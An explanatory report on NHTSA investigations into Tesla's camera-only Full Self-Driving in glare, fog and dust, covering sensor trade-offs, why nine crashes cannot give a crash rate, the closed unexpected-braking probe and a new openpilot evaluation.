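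The calculation also provides the best argument for a second sensor. When the camera and radar disagree, the car can warn the driver and slow down without determining which is right. This is differential testing, the method behind DeepXplore, applied while driving, and the two sensors are less likely to share errors than three networks trained on the same images. A camera-only car has to assess visibility from the same images that poor visibility degrades. The drawback of a second sensor is more warnings, because in this example the sensors also disagree 2% of the time on an empty road.

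The sensors fail under different conditions for physical reasons. A car radar sends out radio waves a few millimetres long, which pass through fog and most dust, and sunlight hardly affects them. But radar locates objects only coarsely, so it can confuse a stopped car with a bridge or sign above the road. LiDAR works without sunlight because it provides its own light, but fog droplets scatter that light. The Volkswagen tests with simulated sunlight showed that glare can affect LiDAR too.

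快科技 quotes a private message in which Musk wrote that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, though he maintained that no good enough radar existed. Suppliers now sell high-resolution imaging radar, so his objection is weaker than it was in 2021.

Measurements would do more than arguments to settle this dispute, and NHTSA has asked for the most important ones: the greatest distances at which Tesla's sensors can detect and classify an object, and how accurately they measure its relative speed, each in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It wants these for every version of the sensing strategy since 2020, which would allow a comparison between cars with and without radar.

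### Why nine crashes give no crash rate

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is one for every 356,000 vehicles. This ratio is almost useless as a measure of risk, because the vehicle count includes every Tesla on which anyone has ever activated FSD in the United States. A useful rate would divide the crashes by the miles FSD has driven in poor visibility, but nobody outside Tesla knows that number.

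The crash rate depends heavily on how many miles FSD drove in glare, fog or dust. Suppose, for illustration, that FSD covered 5 billion miles in the relevant period. If 1% of those miles were in such conditions, nine crashes would mean one every 5.6 million miles. If only 0.1% were, it would be one every 560,000 miles. Even with a perfect count of miles, the rate would still be very uncertain, because nine crashes is a small sample. At 95% confidence, the long-run average behind nine observed crashes could be from about 4 to 17.

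NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by vehicle model and by driving mode, such as FSD or manual driving. It did not ask for mileage by visibility, so Tesla's answer will not show how much people use FSD in fog. To judge whether FSD makes driving in fog more dangerous, NHTSA would also need the crash rate of human drivers in similar conditions on similar roads, since people crash more in fog too.

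The nine crashes are also probably an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting during part of the period. If Tesla identified only half of the crashes, the true rate would be twice the calculated one. Missing reports can also distort comparisons over time, because if Tesla's records improved after 2024, the number of known crashes could rise while the danger stayed the same or fell.

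The definition of a relevant crash has also changed. In 2024, NHTSA counted a crash if FSD had been on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. The July 2026 letter shortens that window to 15 seconds, so a crash 20 seconds after the driver took over no longer counts.

Failures that do not end in a crash leave even less evidence. NHTSA lists no consumer complaints among the reports that led to the engineering analysis. A driver whose car passes through fog without a warning and encounters no obstacle has no reason to complain, and may never know that the detector failed.

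The nine crashes are still relevant, because investigators can show without a crash rate that a safety function fails in conditions drivers often meet. They have to establish how the failure happens and whether it will happen again, and the recordings from the nine crashes may be enough for that.

### The opposite error: braking for nothing

In February 2022 NHTSA opened another investigation, this time into Tesla's software braking too readily. It covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. Drivers using FSD or one of Tesla's simpler assistance systems reported that the car slowed sharply with nothing ahead, typically by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. A drop of 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of 3.4 m/s², about a third of the deceleration in hard braking.

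According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), many of the complaints described shadows on fast roads in sunny weather. This fits the simulator evidence that shadows can mislead driving software, although NHTSA does not establish that shadows caused the braking.

In the unexpected-braking inquiry, NHTSA counted complaints and field reports about roughly 25,900 cars but no collisions, almost the reverse of the numbers in the FSD case. Drivers notice needless braking at once, but they may not notice a missing warning until the car hits something. The agency closed the inquiry without requiring Tesla to act, citing a low demonstrated hazard. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported the closure on 2 July, the date of the letter about "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA states that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists.

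Complaints of false braking rose after Tesla removed radar, although removing it should have reduced false braking if contradictory sensors were the main cause. A news report archived in the AI Incident Database counts 107 complaints in the three months to early 2022, compared with 34 in the 22 months before. NHTSA found that some patterns in Tesla's data matched the timing of the switch to cameras alone. However, Tesla had also recalled FSD software for false braking in October 2021, and NHTSA notes that complaints clustered around such public events.

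In February and March 2022, Tesla released two software updates aimed at needless braking. Incident reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Some owners may have stopped reporting the problem, but the decline suggests that Tesla greatly reduced needless braking without bringing radar back. The figures do not show whether the updates also made the software slower to react to real obstacles in poor visibility, one of the trade-offs NHTSA has now asked about.

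### openpilot and stopped vehicles

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of openpilot, the driver-assistance software that Zhang and colleagues tested in simulation. Lambert reports that the evaluation covers about 30,000 devices, which owners fit to their own cars, and five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles in the same lane. Two of the crashes killed a total of three people, and four of the five caused 11 other injuries. NHTSA is concerned that openpilot may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead.

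Nothing published so far connects these crashes to poor light or visibility. Only one fatal crash has public details, and it happened in Louisiana in February 2026. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) reports that a Toyota hit an unoccupied police car standing in the left lane with its warning lights on. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. The Toyota's driver-assistance device appears to have been running a version of openpilot modified by someone outside the company. Neither account mentions darkness, glare or fog.

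Stopped vehicles are a long-standing weakness of driver assistance, and comma.ai lists them among the things that can affect openpilot's performance. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes two crashes in early 2024 in which a Ford struck stationary vehicles on a motorway. If openpilot missed the police car in a clear image, a detector for poor visibility would not have triggered, and the driver would have needed a warning about the police car itself.
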